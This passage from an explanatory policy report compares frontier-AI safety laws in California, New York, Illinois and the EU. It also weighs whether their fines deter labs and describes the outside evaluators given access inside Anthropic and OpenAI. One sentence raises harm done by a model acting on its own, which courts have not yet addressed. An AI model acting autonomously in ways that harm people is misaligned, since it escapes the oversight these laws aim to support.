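| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a safety report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
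| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; give regulators a framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents; in most cases use outside evaluators |

The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require such audits. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

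These laws now require several things that companies used to do by choice. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and xAI was six months late. California can now fine a large developer that has none. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card. California's law requires such a report by the time the model is released, although a company might still argue that it released an "experimental" version only for evaluation, which the law exempts.

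California requires companies to publish a framework and to follow it. The second requirement matters more because it makes a company's own promises binding. A company can still change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent the withdrawal. It may also lead companies to promise less, since they are now liable if they don't do what they wrote.

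The EU code comes closest to requiring restraint. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for this, but must explain them to a regulator that can ask for more information and impose fines.

Once the law requires a safety measure, it becomes part of what competition requires, and a careful firm no longer loses customers to one that skips it. Outsiders should then stop giving companies credit for it. Publishing a detailed framework in 2023 revealed something about a lab's priorities, whereas a lab that publishes the minimum in 2026 is obeying California law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

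### How large a $1 million fine is

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In Europe the maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | 3% of revenue |
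|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the state threshold) | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
| $20 billion (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 0.005% | 26 minutes | $600 million |
| $67 billion (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026) | 0.0015% | 8 minutes | $2 billion |

Even the smallest company that the state laws cover would earn back the fine in less than a day, and Anthropic would do so in minutes.

Whether that is enough depends on what compliance costs. Suppose a safety report takes $300,000 of staff time and does not delay the launch. A firm facing a $1 million fine will write the report if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 30%. A missing report is easy to notice, so the fine is big enough for this purpose.

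The $1 million fine is far too small to deter a lab if complying means delaying a launch. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%, launching it three weeks earlier would bring in about $190 million, so a firm that cared only about revenue would launch and pay the fine. A company with sales at the $500 million threshold would gain about $1.4 million, also more than the fine. A European fine of $2 billion would deter Anthropic if the chance of paying it were above about 10%. The state laws can therefore raise the level of disclosure that competition requires, but they give a lab little reason to delay a launch.

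Lawsuits may give companies more reason to be careful than fines do. Duball reported that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Nobody knows how courts will treat harm done by a model acting on its own, so a company cannot budget for such damages as it can for a $1 million fine.

### Assessors inside the labs

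In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outsiders more access than any of these American laws required. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with access for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

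| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company may withhold | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

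Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's assessment of Anthropic in October. OpenAI's right to request delays could matter as much. If a report on a new model's dangers appears two months after the release, customers and regulators learn about them when millions of people are already using the model.

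Still, companies had avoided promises of this kind. None of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 let outside evaluators write and publish their reports without interference. The access costs little money, but it gives critics material and could slow a release. The companies also had selfish reasons to agree. Both had recently disclosed embarrassing incidents and had just promised the White House that they would have independent auditors, and a favourable report from METR would reassure investors.

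The comparison with bank examiners is also inexact because METR has less power. A bank cannot ask its examiner to leave, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR depends on the labs' continued consent and can only publish what it finds, although even that is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. Amodei's proposed law would prevent a lab from sending its evaluators away when it disliked their findings.
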